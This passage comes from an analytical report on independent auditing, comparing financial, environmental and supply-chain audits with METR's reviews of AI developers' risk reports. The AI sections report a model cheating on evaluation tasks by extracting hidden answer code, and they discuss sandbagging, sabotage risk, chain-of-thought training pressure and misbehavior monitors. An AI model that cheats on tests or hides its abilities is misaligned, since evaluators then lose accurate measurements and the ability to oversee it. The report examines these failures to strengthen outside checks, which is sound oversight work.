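Meta called the proposal a political stunt. *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (Meta, 2023) objected that the FTC was relying on a report about the first six months of a 20-year order, just before the next report was due. It predicted that the assessor would find substantial progress, and said that the second assessment had already taken more than 200,000 audit hours, or roughly 50 people working full-time for two years. Meta also quoted Protiviti's favorable remarks, much as Wirecard had done with KPMG's report.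 In a formal response the following April, Meta (2024) maintained that it had already addressed the findings and that they affirmed its program was effective.

The dispute then turned to whether the FTC could change the order. At a hearing (FTC, 2024), Meta's lawyer said the company vigorously disputed the facts, but argued mainly that the agency lacked the authority. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025) rejected that argument in January 2025. It decided only that the FTC could hold proceedings to change the order, not whether Protiviti's findings justified the changes.

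### Did the clause work?

PwC found effective controls, and Protiviti, working under a rule against relying on management, found substantial gaps. Much else had changed between the two assessments, so the rule may not explain the difference.

| | PwC's 2017 report | Protiviti's 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Two years | Six months |
| Privacy program | Set up under the 2012 order | Rebuilt under the new order |
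| Benchmark | Criteria developed by Facebook | Detailed FTC requirements and government principles |
| Main conclusion | Controls were effective | Foundations in place, substantial gaps |

The new program was only six months old when Protiviti began the final write-up of its review, and Facebook had already told the FTC that more work lay ahead. PwC might well have found gaps in it too. The order also required Protiviti to identify any gaps or weaknesses, whereas PwC's main task was to say whether the controls were effective overall. An assessor can notice many weaknesses and still give a favorable overall opinion, so this instruction alone could explain much of the difference. After a $5 billion penalty, any assessor would also have known that the FTC would read its report closely.

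The best evidence that the clause helped is that the FTC could use Protiviti's report. An assessor that has to link each finding to specific evidence gives a regulator something to follow up, and FTC staff based a large part of their 2023 case on Protiviti's findings. But they also took testimony and gathered documents themselves, so they may not have considered the report sufficient.

The clause probably helped, but less than the detailed benchmark and the requirement to list weaknesses. A rule on evidence does little if the company chooses an easy standard, because the assessor will then collect excellent evidence that the company met it. The FTC could test this by requesting the files behind both reports and counting the findings in each that relied mainly on managers' statements.

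## What happens when the audited company picks and pays the auditor

Wirecard paid EY, and Facebook picked and paid PwC. Both auditors wrote favorable reports that later looked bad, but neither case shows how much the money mattered, because nobody knows what they would have written if someone else had paid them. To find out, researchers would have to change who picks and pays the auditor at some companies but not others, then check all the auditors' reports against the truth. Four economists did this with factories in western India.

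### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an audit firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the smoke and wastewater, and send the results to the plant and the state regulator. Gujarat's High Court, which set up the system, added safeguards against conflicts of interest. Audit teams need scientific qualifications and must be recertified every two years, and a firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. A firm that files a false report can lose its certification.

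The safeguards did not work well. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants that disclosed a price paid about $480 on average for an audit, and some people said a report could cost as little as $200. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about $800, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. The regulator gave their reports only a cursory review.

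The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240, the control group, to hire their own auditors as before.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat check but not where it would happen. In the second year, their pay also depended on accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the colleges' readings earned about $1,050 per plant, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

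### What the repeat measurements found

Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some control plants, without warning the auditors that this could happen. The auditors' reports on those plants were badly wrong. For suspended particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke, the auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

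The colleges' readings didn't bunch the way the auditors' did, so the bunching can't be explained by plants saving money by cleaning their smoke just enough to stay legal. The auditors were evidently inventing numbers that would keep a plant out of trouble without attracting attention. The colleges also found more very clean readings than the auditors had reported, which makes sense if the auditors had never measured anything.

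Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings at control plants falsely showed compliance with the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Some false reporting continued. At the plants with assigned auditors, 39% of particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading under the new system than under the old one. The improvement therefore came from giving firms that already knew how to measure pollution a reason to do so more often, rather than from attracting more honest or more competent auditors.

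Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at the treated plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the control plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator treated violations, since it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few control plants had extreme readings. When the researchers capped those readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

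### Why nobody can say which part worked

Every treated plant got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubt that some would work alone. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers, or share the money with the plant. If auditors weren't assigned at random, a reputation for leniency would still help them win clients. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the measurements would have a reason to skip them.

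Reported pollution at treated plants had been drifting down, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to control plants when the accuracy bonuses began. The bonuses probably contributed to the jump, but all the treated plants' auditors became eligible at once, so another change at the start of that year could be responsible. Tentative evidence also suggests that audit firms reported more accurately at control plants after a recent repeat check, perhaps because they realized those plants could be checked too.

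The Gujarat evidence supports central payment combined with random assignment, an adequate fee, repeat checks and, later, bonuses, so it doesn't prove that central payment works on its own. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They also warn that, over a longer period, the people doing the repeat checks might start colluding with the auditors.

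An AI auditor's work would be harder to check by repeating it. A second evaluator could rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model, much as a second team can remeasure smoke with the same equipment ten days later. But no instrument measures whether a developer's overall safety argument is sound, so nobody could pay auditors a bonus for judging that correctly.

### Who pays for factory inspections

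International brands often require audits of working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Sometimes the brand pays, and sometimes the factory or its agent does. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Auditors recorded about 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, or roughly 6 per audit instead of 6.5.

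The researchers compared audits of the same factory over time, so the result doesn't simply reflect better factories paying for their own audits. People they interviewed also said that brands did not use a factory's record to decide who paid. But the choice wasn't random, and payment was a background variable in a study mainly about the auditors themselves. Nobody reinspected the factories, so a violation missing from an audit could be one that the auditor overlooked or one that the factory had fixed.

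Payment was also only one of several influences of similar size. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer violations, and all-female teams recorded about 6% more than all-male teams. Teams also recorded about 0.14 more violations for each extra training course their best-trained member had taken, so four or five courses would roughly offset the effect of who paid.

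Payment seems to have had a much smaller effect than in Gujarat, although the two studies measured different things. One likely reason is that the brands wanted the audits and used the results, even when the factory paid. The auditing company also had a reputation with those brands to protect. In Gujarat, the plant picked the auditor, negotiated the price and sent the audit report to a regulator that had stopped taking such reports seriously. If this explanation is right, who pays the auditor matters less than whether the auditor has to please the company it audits.

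### Bias that auditors don't notice

The auditors in Gujarat who invented readings must have known what they were doing, but an auditor who accepts a client's optimistic estimate may sincerely believe it. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this "moral seduction" and argues that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

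In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a Big Four firm five cases that had no clear answer under accounting rules. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the others read that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, and the second group 21%.

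The difference is modest, and the difference on a related measure, how favorably the auditors valued the disputed items, was not statistically significant. But there was no real client or fee, so a sentence about who had hired them was apparently enough to shift their judgment. These auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction that the Supreme Court later overturned, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

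In a second experiment, with 112 people who were not professional auditors, a buyer and a seller, each with an adviser, negotiated over a company. The advisers then privately estimated the company's value and earned a bonus if they came close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had settled on. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers $9.8 million, so they were unable to be impartial even with a financial reason to be. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

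The way the advisers were paid made no significant difference to these private estimates. Some received a fixed fee, some received a share of the result, and some hoped for future business from their principal. A third experiment, in which everyone received a fixed fee, found the same kind of bias. In that experiment, 57% of the advisers bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% of the estimates were.

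This suggests that a flat fee may not make auditors neutral, but the second experiment had only 56 advisers split among six groups, too few to rule out a moderate effect of pay. The advisers also had a side to help, whereas an auditor working for an outside body has less reason to see the company as a client. The experiments apply more directly to an evaluator that advises a developer on its safety plan and later audits the same plan. Even if it takes no money for the audit, it may find the plan more convincing than an evaluator who hadn't advised on it would.

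Penalties can deter an auditor who knows it is being lenient, but they do much less to reduce bias the auditor can't see. Repeat checks are more useful against that bias because they can show everyone, including the auditor, a pattern of errors that favor the company.

### The evidence from listed companies

Some studies of financial auditors have found no sign that fees make auditors more lenient. These studies often examine going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the coming year. The warning can frighten lenders and customers, so an auditor afraid of losing the client has a motive to leave it out. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between these warnings and auditors' fees, whether for consulting and other extra services, for the audit itself, or in total.

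In a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the accounting professor Jere Francis (2000) reported "the exact opposite" of what critics feared. Local offices of the biggest accounting firms were more likely to give going-concern warnings to their larger clients, and gave them less freedom to adjust their reported earnings. Francis held a professorship named after KPMG, one of those firms, but that is no reason to dismiss the data.

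The usual explanation is that auditors have too much to lose. A firm with hundreds of clients would be foolish to risk losing them all for the sake of one, and a large client is especially dangerous because its collapse would bring more publicity and bigger lawsuits. DeFond and colleagues thought their results fitted this argument.

The more recent *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality* is less reassuring. Biswas, Griffin and Lont used a different statistical method and found that higher fees for extra services did reduce the share of going-concern opinions around 2002, when Congress tightened the rules on auditors.

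Even if the earlier studies are right, they can't settle whether companies should pick and pay their auditors, because they only compare clients that pay more with clients that pay less. Financial trouble may also raise both a company's fees, because it needs more audit work, and its chance of a warning, which could hide the effect of fee dependence. And auditors have strong reasons to be honest in going-concern opinions, because people notice when a company goes bankrupt three months after its auditor raised no concerns. The same auditor could be more lenient about an estimate that nobody will ever check.

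The findings from Gujarat and from listed companies are therefore compatible. Payment by the audited company probably distorts audits most when a false report is unlikely to be discovered and the auditor has little to lose if it is. A separate paper by the same researchers found some evidence that more accurate auditors in Gujarat could charge higher prices, so reputation had some value even there, but not enough to keep auditors honest.

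Many AI audits may be closer to the Gujarat case. A false statement about a model's training might never be discovered, and outsiders who can't see the records would struggle to sue over it. There are also few frontier developers, so one of them could easily provide a third of a specialist auditor's income. An unpaid evaluator avoids this financial dependence but may still rely on the developer for access.

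### One client's fees against the risk of a repeat check

An auditor's incentive to report a problem depends heavily on the chance of a repeat check. Suppose an auditor discovers that an important claim by a developer is false. The auditor makes a profit of $100,000 a year from this client and expects five more years of work if it keeps quiet. If it reports the problem, the client will leave and the auditor will lose $500,000 in profit.

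Suppose the auditor will lose $4 million in other business, fines and legal claims if someone exposes its silence. Suppose also that the problem can come out only through a repeat check, which would find it 80% of the time. The expected cost of silence is then the chance of a repeat check, times 0.8, times $4 million.

| Chance of a repeat check | Expected cost of silence | Net gain from silence |
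|---|---|---|
| 2% | $64,000 | $436,000 |
| 5% | $160,000 | $340,000 |
| 10% | $320,000 | $180,000 |
| 20% | $640,000 | −$140,000 |
| 50% | $1,600,000 | −$1,100,000 |

The auditor no longer profits from staying silent once the chance of being checked reaches about 16%. The figures behind this threshold are invented, so it is a coincidence that Gujarat's 20% rate would be just enough.

The result also depends heavily on what the auditor can lose. For a new firm whose whole business is worth $600,000, the expected cost of staying silent is at most $480,000, even if a repeat check is certain. The firm would still profit from silence, and a larger fine wouldn't change that if it could go bankrupt instead of paying. The argument from reputation is therefore more convincing for a Big Four firm than for a small start-up.

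If an outside body assigns the auditor at random and the client can't drop it, the $500,000 no longer affects the auditor's decision, and the auditor has no financial reason to keep quiet unless the client offers a bribe. A $50,000 bribe stops being worth taking once the chance of a repeat check reaches about 1.6%, so random assignment cuts the necessary rate of checking by nine tenths. Some checking is still needed, because without it even a small bribe would be worth taking.

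Real auditors are rarely this calculating. Many would report the problem because it is their job. Others, judging by the advisers in the bias experiments, would persuade themselves there was no problem.

### The allegations against Delve

Businesses often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor describes and tests the supplier's controls over customer data. The supplier picks and pays the auditor, usually because it needs the report to make a sale. Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sold software to speed up the process.

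In March 2026, *Delve*, by the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026), accused the company Delve of producing fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them. The audit firms involved were allegedly "certification mills" that approved whatever they received. The accusations draw on leaked draft reports. *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, says an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports found test results and conclusions already written. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of them were nearly identical, down to the same typo.

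Delve disputes the claims. It attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. WeMoral reports that Delve's chief executive called the source a hacker rather than a whistleblower.

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the accusations against Delve. The more established outlets have reported them without confirming them, and IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) discusses what they would mean "if accurate". Several customers have said they are moving to rivals, and WeMoral reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve and that a class action followed. These are signs of lost confidence in Delve, but they don't establish that the accusations are true.

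Delve's explanation could account for a lot. Audit reports contain plenty of standard wording, and a typo in a template would appear in every report made from it. A template would not explain why the drafts contained results of tests that no auditor had carried out, if they really did. Even then, the software might have filled in expected results for auditors to check and correct later. The audit firms' working papers should settle this, because they would show whether and when anyone looked at a customer's systems.

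The arrangement would be risky even if every report were honest. If an audit firm gets 50 clients through one platform, it could lose the other 49 by failing one. In the calculation above, the firm would then lose far more than $500,000 by reporting honestly. Few readers of a SOC 2 report can repeat the auditor's tests.

Captain Compliance says that some Delve customers paid only $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that included several certifications. In Gujarat, prices below the cost of the work were an early sign that auditors weren't doing it. Delve's prices may be low because software can collect some evidence very cheaply, but a customer can't tell from the price whether the software saved the auditor some paperwork or replaced the audit. IANS notes that liability may fall on the companies that relied on flawed certifications, which gives them good reason to ask the audit firm what it tested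 itself.

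## Outside reviews based on what AI developers wrote and answered

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, so it has no fees to lose by reporting a problem. However, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to their models, and most of what it knows about how a developer trained a model comes from that developer. Since August 2025, METR has published several reviews that rely heavily on developers' documents and answers. It describes its work in unusual detail, so readers can often tell which claims it checked.

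### The first assurance checklist

OpenAI let METR test GPT-5 before releasing it in August 2025. METR could measure how well the model did on its tasks, but the scores would have been misleading if OpenAI had trained the model to hide an ability or had given METR a version without an important tool. METR couldn't see either from outside, so it wrote the assurance checklist, a list of assumptions for OpenAI to confirm. METR said in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers had made it more confident that its results were not misleading.

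METR also had an AI system read GPT-5's chain of thought, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The chain of thought was first-hand evidence, but it was useful only if OpenAI had not penalized suspicious reasoning during training, and only OpenAI could confirm that.

Lucas Sato of METR said in an online comment that the published report left out some details of the checklist and its specific wording, but that none of the omissions had affected METR's conclusions. That may be true, but without the wording, readers can't tell whether OpenAI's assurances covered accidents as well as deliberate training.

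For a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a table with its key assumptions in one column and a "Summarized assertion from OpenAI" in the other. One assertion was that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities. A careful reader can see from the column's label that METR did not establish this itself. But a summary can omit a qualification, such as "as far as we know", that an auditor would want to ask about.

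### What METR asked Anthropic to confirm

In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. After about two months of exchanges with Anthropic, METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low. METR read unredacted drafts and some internal test data, and questioned Anthropic's staff in writing and on calls.

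METR published its checklist for this review but not Anthropic's answers, and it did not say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. METR wanted confirmation that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that was meant to silently reduce a relevant ability, or that would predictably do so. It also asked Anthropic to confirm that it had not altered the model's chain of thought, directly trained it to win human approval, or directly penalized it for mentioning deception, cheating or other misaligned behavior. Another assumption was that the model did not do large amounts of hidden computation between the words it wrote.

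Other items concerned METR's own tests. METR assumed that it had enough access to get the best performance Anthropic had seen from the model, that it could read the raw reasoning, and that the model had no abilities that depended on tools METR lacked. It could check some of this, for instance by comparing its scores with Anthropic's. But it also asked Anthropic to confirm that it had shared everything researchers would consider essential for judging how capable the model might be. As with written representations in a financial audit, only the company can answer that, and its answer proves very little.

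Several items covered only what Anthropic knew. A developer that had never looked for a problem could truthfully confirm that there was "no known reason" for the reasoning to be misleading. METR avoided this problem in one item by asking Anthropic to confirm both that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose and that Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected it. The other items would have been more useful with a similar condition.

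### One employee interview

After reading the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them and so couldn't just repeat them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it finished the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between Anthropic's answers and what that employee believed.

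One interview is weak support for a checklist that covered everything from training to test access. Few employees would know about all of it, and METR didn't say which items the one interviewed could speak to. METR did disclose that there was only one interview, but elsewhere in the same document it mentions efforts to verify the answers through "employee interviews", and a reader who saw only that phrase would assume much more checking.

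METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers. This takes almost no effort and gives anyone who knows an answer is wrong a chance to object. When METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle on the risk report or the documents behind it, Anthropic said it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety policy related to sabotage. This was inquiry again, on a question that a company has an obvious reason to answer reassuringly.

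METR considered testing the monitoring systems that Anthropic uses to spot misbehavior by running them on its own collection of transcripts in which models misbehave. After consulting Anthropic's researchers, it dropped the idea because the behaviors in the collection did not closely match those the monitors were meant to detect. The reason is plausible, but the decision left METR with only Anthropic's evidence of how accurate the monitors were.

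### The answer Anthropic revised

In its first response to the checklist, Anthropic indicated that it had put negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report.

The correction affected METR's assessment. METR cited the pressure when it criticized Anthropic's reasoning on two of its three main claims about Opus 4, and it only "mostly" agreed with those two claims. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the drafting and review process had also supported changes to training meant to make the models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

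This is probably the best argument for sending developers questionnaires. A simple request for details led Anthropic to find and correct an error in a statement that would otherwise have supported a published safety argument. But METR had no training records to compare with the answer, so the correction depended on Anthropic's willingness to look again and report an awkward result. A busier or less scrupulous developer could have repeated its first answer, and METR would have had trouble telling that it was wrong.

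Whoever gave the first answer probably had not investigated thoroughly, and there is no sign that they were dishonest. The second answer could be incomplete for the same reason. METR described the pressure as "limited" and published no figure, so readers don't know how much of the training it affected. They also don't know how Anthropic found out.

### Compute estimates that METR could not verify

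Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It relied partly on an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", the computing power a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. For example, if a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms have become twice as efficient, effective compute has grown sixfold. An outsider might be able to confirm the tripling from a cloud provider's records, but the estimate that efficiency doubled would come from the developer's own experiments.

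Anthropic at first told METR little about its method. It later explained how it had estimated the improvement in algorithms, and said whether the model's final score on a programming benchmark fitted projections from early in one stage of training. METR wrote that it could not directly verify the estimates.

METR said the estimates and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 were the only redacted information that was material to its assessment. The public couldn't see the estimates, and METR couldn't check them. METR had measured how long a software task Opus 4 could complete, so it would probably have reached a similar view of the model without the estimates. They would matter much more for a model that METR hadn't tested.

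METR disclosed all this, but it explained why the estimates were important in the main text and mentioned in the appendix that it couldn't verify them. A hurried reader could easily miss the connection.

### Objections settled in private

In February and March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and asked more than two dozen questions. The resulting *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) marks the objections that METR dropped or downgraded because of private correspondence. This is useful because most readers would otherwise never know about those objections.

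Some of the answers replaced evidence that METR might have examined itself. For instance, METR had objected that Anthropic could learn more from a test built around impossible tasks if it read the transcripts to see whether the model reasoned openly about its decisions to cheat. Anthropic replied that the model generally did. METR removed the objection, and its review doesn't mention reading any of the transcripts.

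In another case, Anthropic used an AI system to scan its training tasks for incentives to seek power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that people had done a basic check of those. Partly because of this explanation, METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor. The explanation is reasonable, but METR could have asked for 20 of the unscanned tasks and read them.

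Candid answers sometimes made METR more doubtful. Anthropic admitted that one of its experiments had flawed methods and had probably overstated what Opus 4.6 could do. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes elsewhere in the report.

### A survey of 16 employees

METR's May 2026 review of another Anthropic report was much tougher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, including AI research. The model did so well on most of the relevant tests that they no longer showed its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that no participant thought it could.

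METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reports that five of the 16 had first given a different answer. As METR had noted in March, three had said it was likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and said that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question again, but Anthropic counted this person as a "no" because the original answer was "clearly" about something different.

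METR saw the survey questions but only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. But Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied higher risk, so nobody would have found out if any of the other 11 had misread the question in a way that understated the risk.

The questions were also too coarse, since the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. Employees also read in the survey that it was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and its most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

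METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It still agreed, but rather than accept an assertion, it told readers that it was relying on its own tests and on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating an important field of research.

Evidence from months of public use arrives only after the developer has released the model, so a reviewer working before the release would not have it. METR said that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the problems critical if the answers had not been good enough.

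METR also published a second version of the review that accounts for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. In that version, the miscounted answer appears only in an appendix, not in the list of problems. METR is right to recommend the original version, because a reviewer that publishes only its view of the corrected report hides how reliable the company's first attempt was.

### The failed measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

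In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had access to the model and its raw reasoning, and OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR intended to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. But it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

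The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that the model was not significantly ahead of existing models at software and research tasks, and so could not fully automate AI research.

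OpenAI produced those scores itself, and METR doesn't mention trying to repeat the tests. If the model also cheated on OpenAI's tests, the scores would be too high, which would make METR's conclusion safer. The scores would be dangerously misleading if the model had underperformed or if OpenAI had left out its best results. OpenAI doesn't control the trend, but the trend can only predict what a typical new model will do, and METR needed to know whether this one was exceptional. METR's conclusion was probably right, but it had much less evidence of its own than it had planned to gather.

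METR was also reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model misbehaving and had told METR about it. It credited OpenAI with several safety practices, including not training against the chain of thought, but did not describe any check that OpenAI had avoided such training. Anthropic's revised answer had given METR good reason to want such a check.

METR did warn readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The warning is more honest than most disclaimers, but it doesn't specify that the statement about training rests on OpenAI's word.

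### A review of one internal document

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on even less information. The three METR researchers used only the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later.

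*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sums up the October review as questioning Anthropic's methods while affirming that the risk is low. Jurkovic and her coauthors' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities rather than because of its safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of what Anthropic would need to rule out misalignment with confidence.

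So a reviewer who tests nothing can still be skeptical. The reviewers also read the unredacted document, and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. But they could learn only from problems that Anthropic had found and written down. They stated this limit at the top of the review.

### Which claims had outside support

| What the developer asserted | What corroborated it | Did METR tell the reader about the gap? |
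|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's checklist answers on GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR's review of the model's reasoning, in part | Partly; it withheld the checklist's wording |
| Anthropic's checklist answers on Opus 4 (October 2025) | One employee interview | Yes |
| Negligible training pressure on the reasoning (October 2025) | Nothing; Anthropic withdrew the answer | Yes |
| Growth in effective compute (October 2025) | No direct check; METR's own capability tests gave indirect support | Yes, in an appendix |
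| Opus 4.6 generally reasons openly about cheating in one test (March 2026) | No check described | Yes; METR cited private correspondence |
| No surveyed employee thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold (May 2026) | Nothing; Anthropic's own details contradicted it | Yes |
| Benchmark scores for GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | The long-term trend, indirectly | Yes |
| OpenAI did not train against GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning (June 2026) | No check described | Only through a general warning |
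| The facts in Anthropic's internal report (October 2026) | No check in this review | Yes, at the top |

METR relied on uncorroborated statements in nearly all of these reviews. It rarely accepted an assertion in this forecast's sense, because it usually told readers what it hadn't checked. The clearest exception is its remark about OpenAI's training, but it based its main conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol on the model's capabilities, so that conclusion would hold even if the remark were wrong. An evaluator with the same evidence that was less open about what it hadn't checked would have accepted most of the assertions in the table.

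### Anthropic's later disclosures about its training

Anthropic has since reported several errors of the kind METR asked about in 2025. It disclosed one in April 2026, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of training episodes, the system that scored the model had accidentally received the model's chain of thought, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error had affected Opus 4.6, and nobody had noticed it for a long time. Redwood Research also describes another, earlier error in Opus 4.6's training that affected far fewer episodes.

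METR published its review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 less than a month before the April disclosure, and the review mentions neither error. If Anthropic didn't yet know about the larger error, METR couldn't have learned of it by questioning the company's managers.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers newer models. According to a summary on the trading platform Webull, the reasoning had leaked into the scoring in an estimated 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called this a lower bound and said new controls should bring the rate below 0.1%. The 2.7% doesn't show an improvement on the earlier 8%, because the true figure may be higher.

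These disclosures do not show whether Anthropic's earlier assurances were accurate. Its first answer in 2025 concerned older models, and the company had already withdrawn it. Nobody has published a figure for Opus 4 that could be compared with the 8% or the 2.7%. It is also unclear whether Anthropic ever assured METR that the newer models' reasoning had been free of such pressure.

The disclosures show that Anthropic could make this mistake repeatedly without knowing it, even after changing its training to make reasoning easier to monitor. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the errors, but a developer's sincere "no" is weak evidence if nobody has checked the scoring code.

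An auditor with access to the training records could have found errors this large with fairly little work. If it had picked 100 episodes at random and checked whether the scoring system received the reasoning in each, it would almost certainly have found at least one case if the leak affected 8% of episodes. At 2.7%, it would have had about a 94% chance. To have a 95% chance of finding a case at Anthropic's target of 0.1%, it would need to check about 3,000 episodes, so it would probably want to automate the search. It should also sample each stage of training separately, because the smaller error in Opus 4.6 was concentrated near the end of training.

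## Outside assessments with access inside AI developers

In its document-based reviews, METR could question a developer's account of its training and monitoring but had few ways to check it. During 2026, developers let METR's staff see unreleased models, internal data and raw records, and sometimes work alongside employees. An evaluator with this access can gather much better evidence but also has more to lose, because the developer can withdraw the access. The developer also usually decides how much of the evidence the public will see.

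### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied nonpublic information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast its models were improving. METR tested the models, wrote each company a private report, and asked which nonpublic facts METR could disclose. It then wrote the public report.

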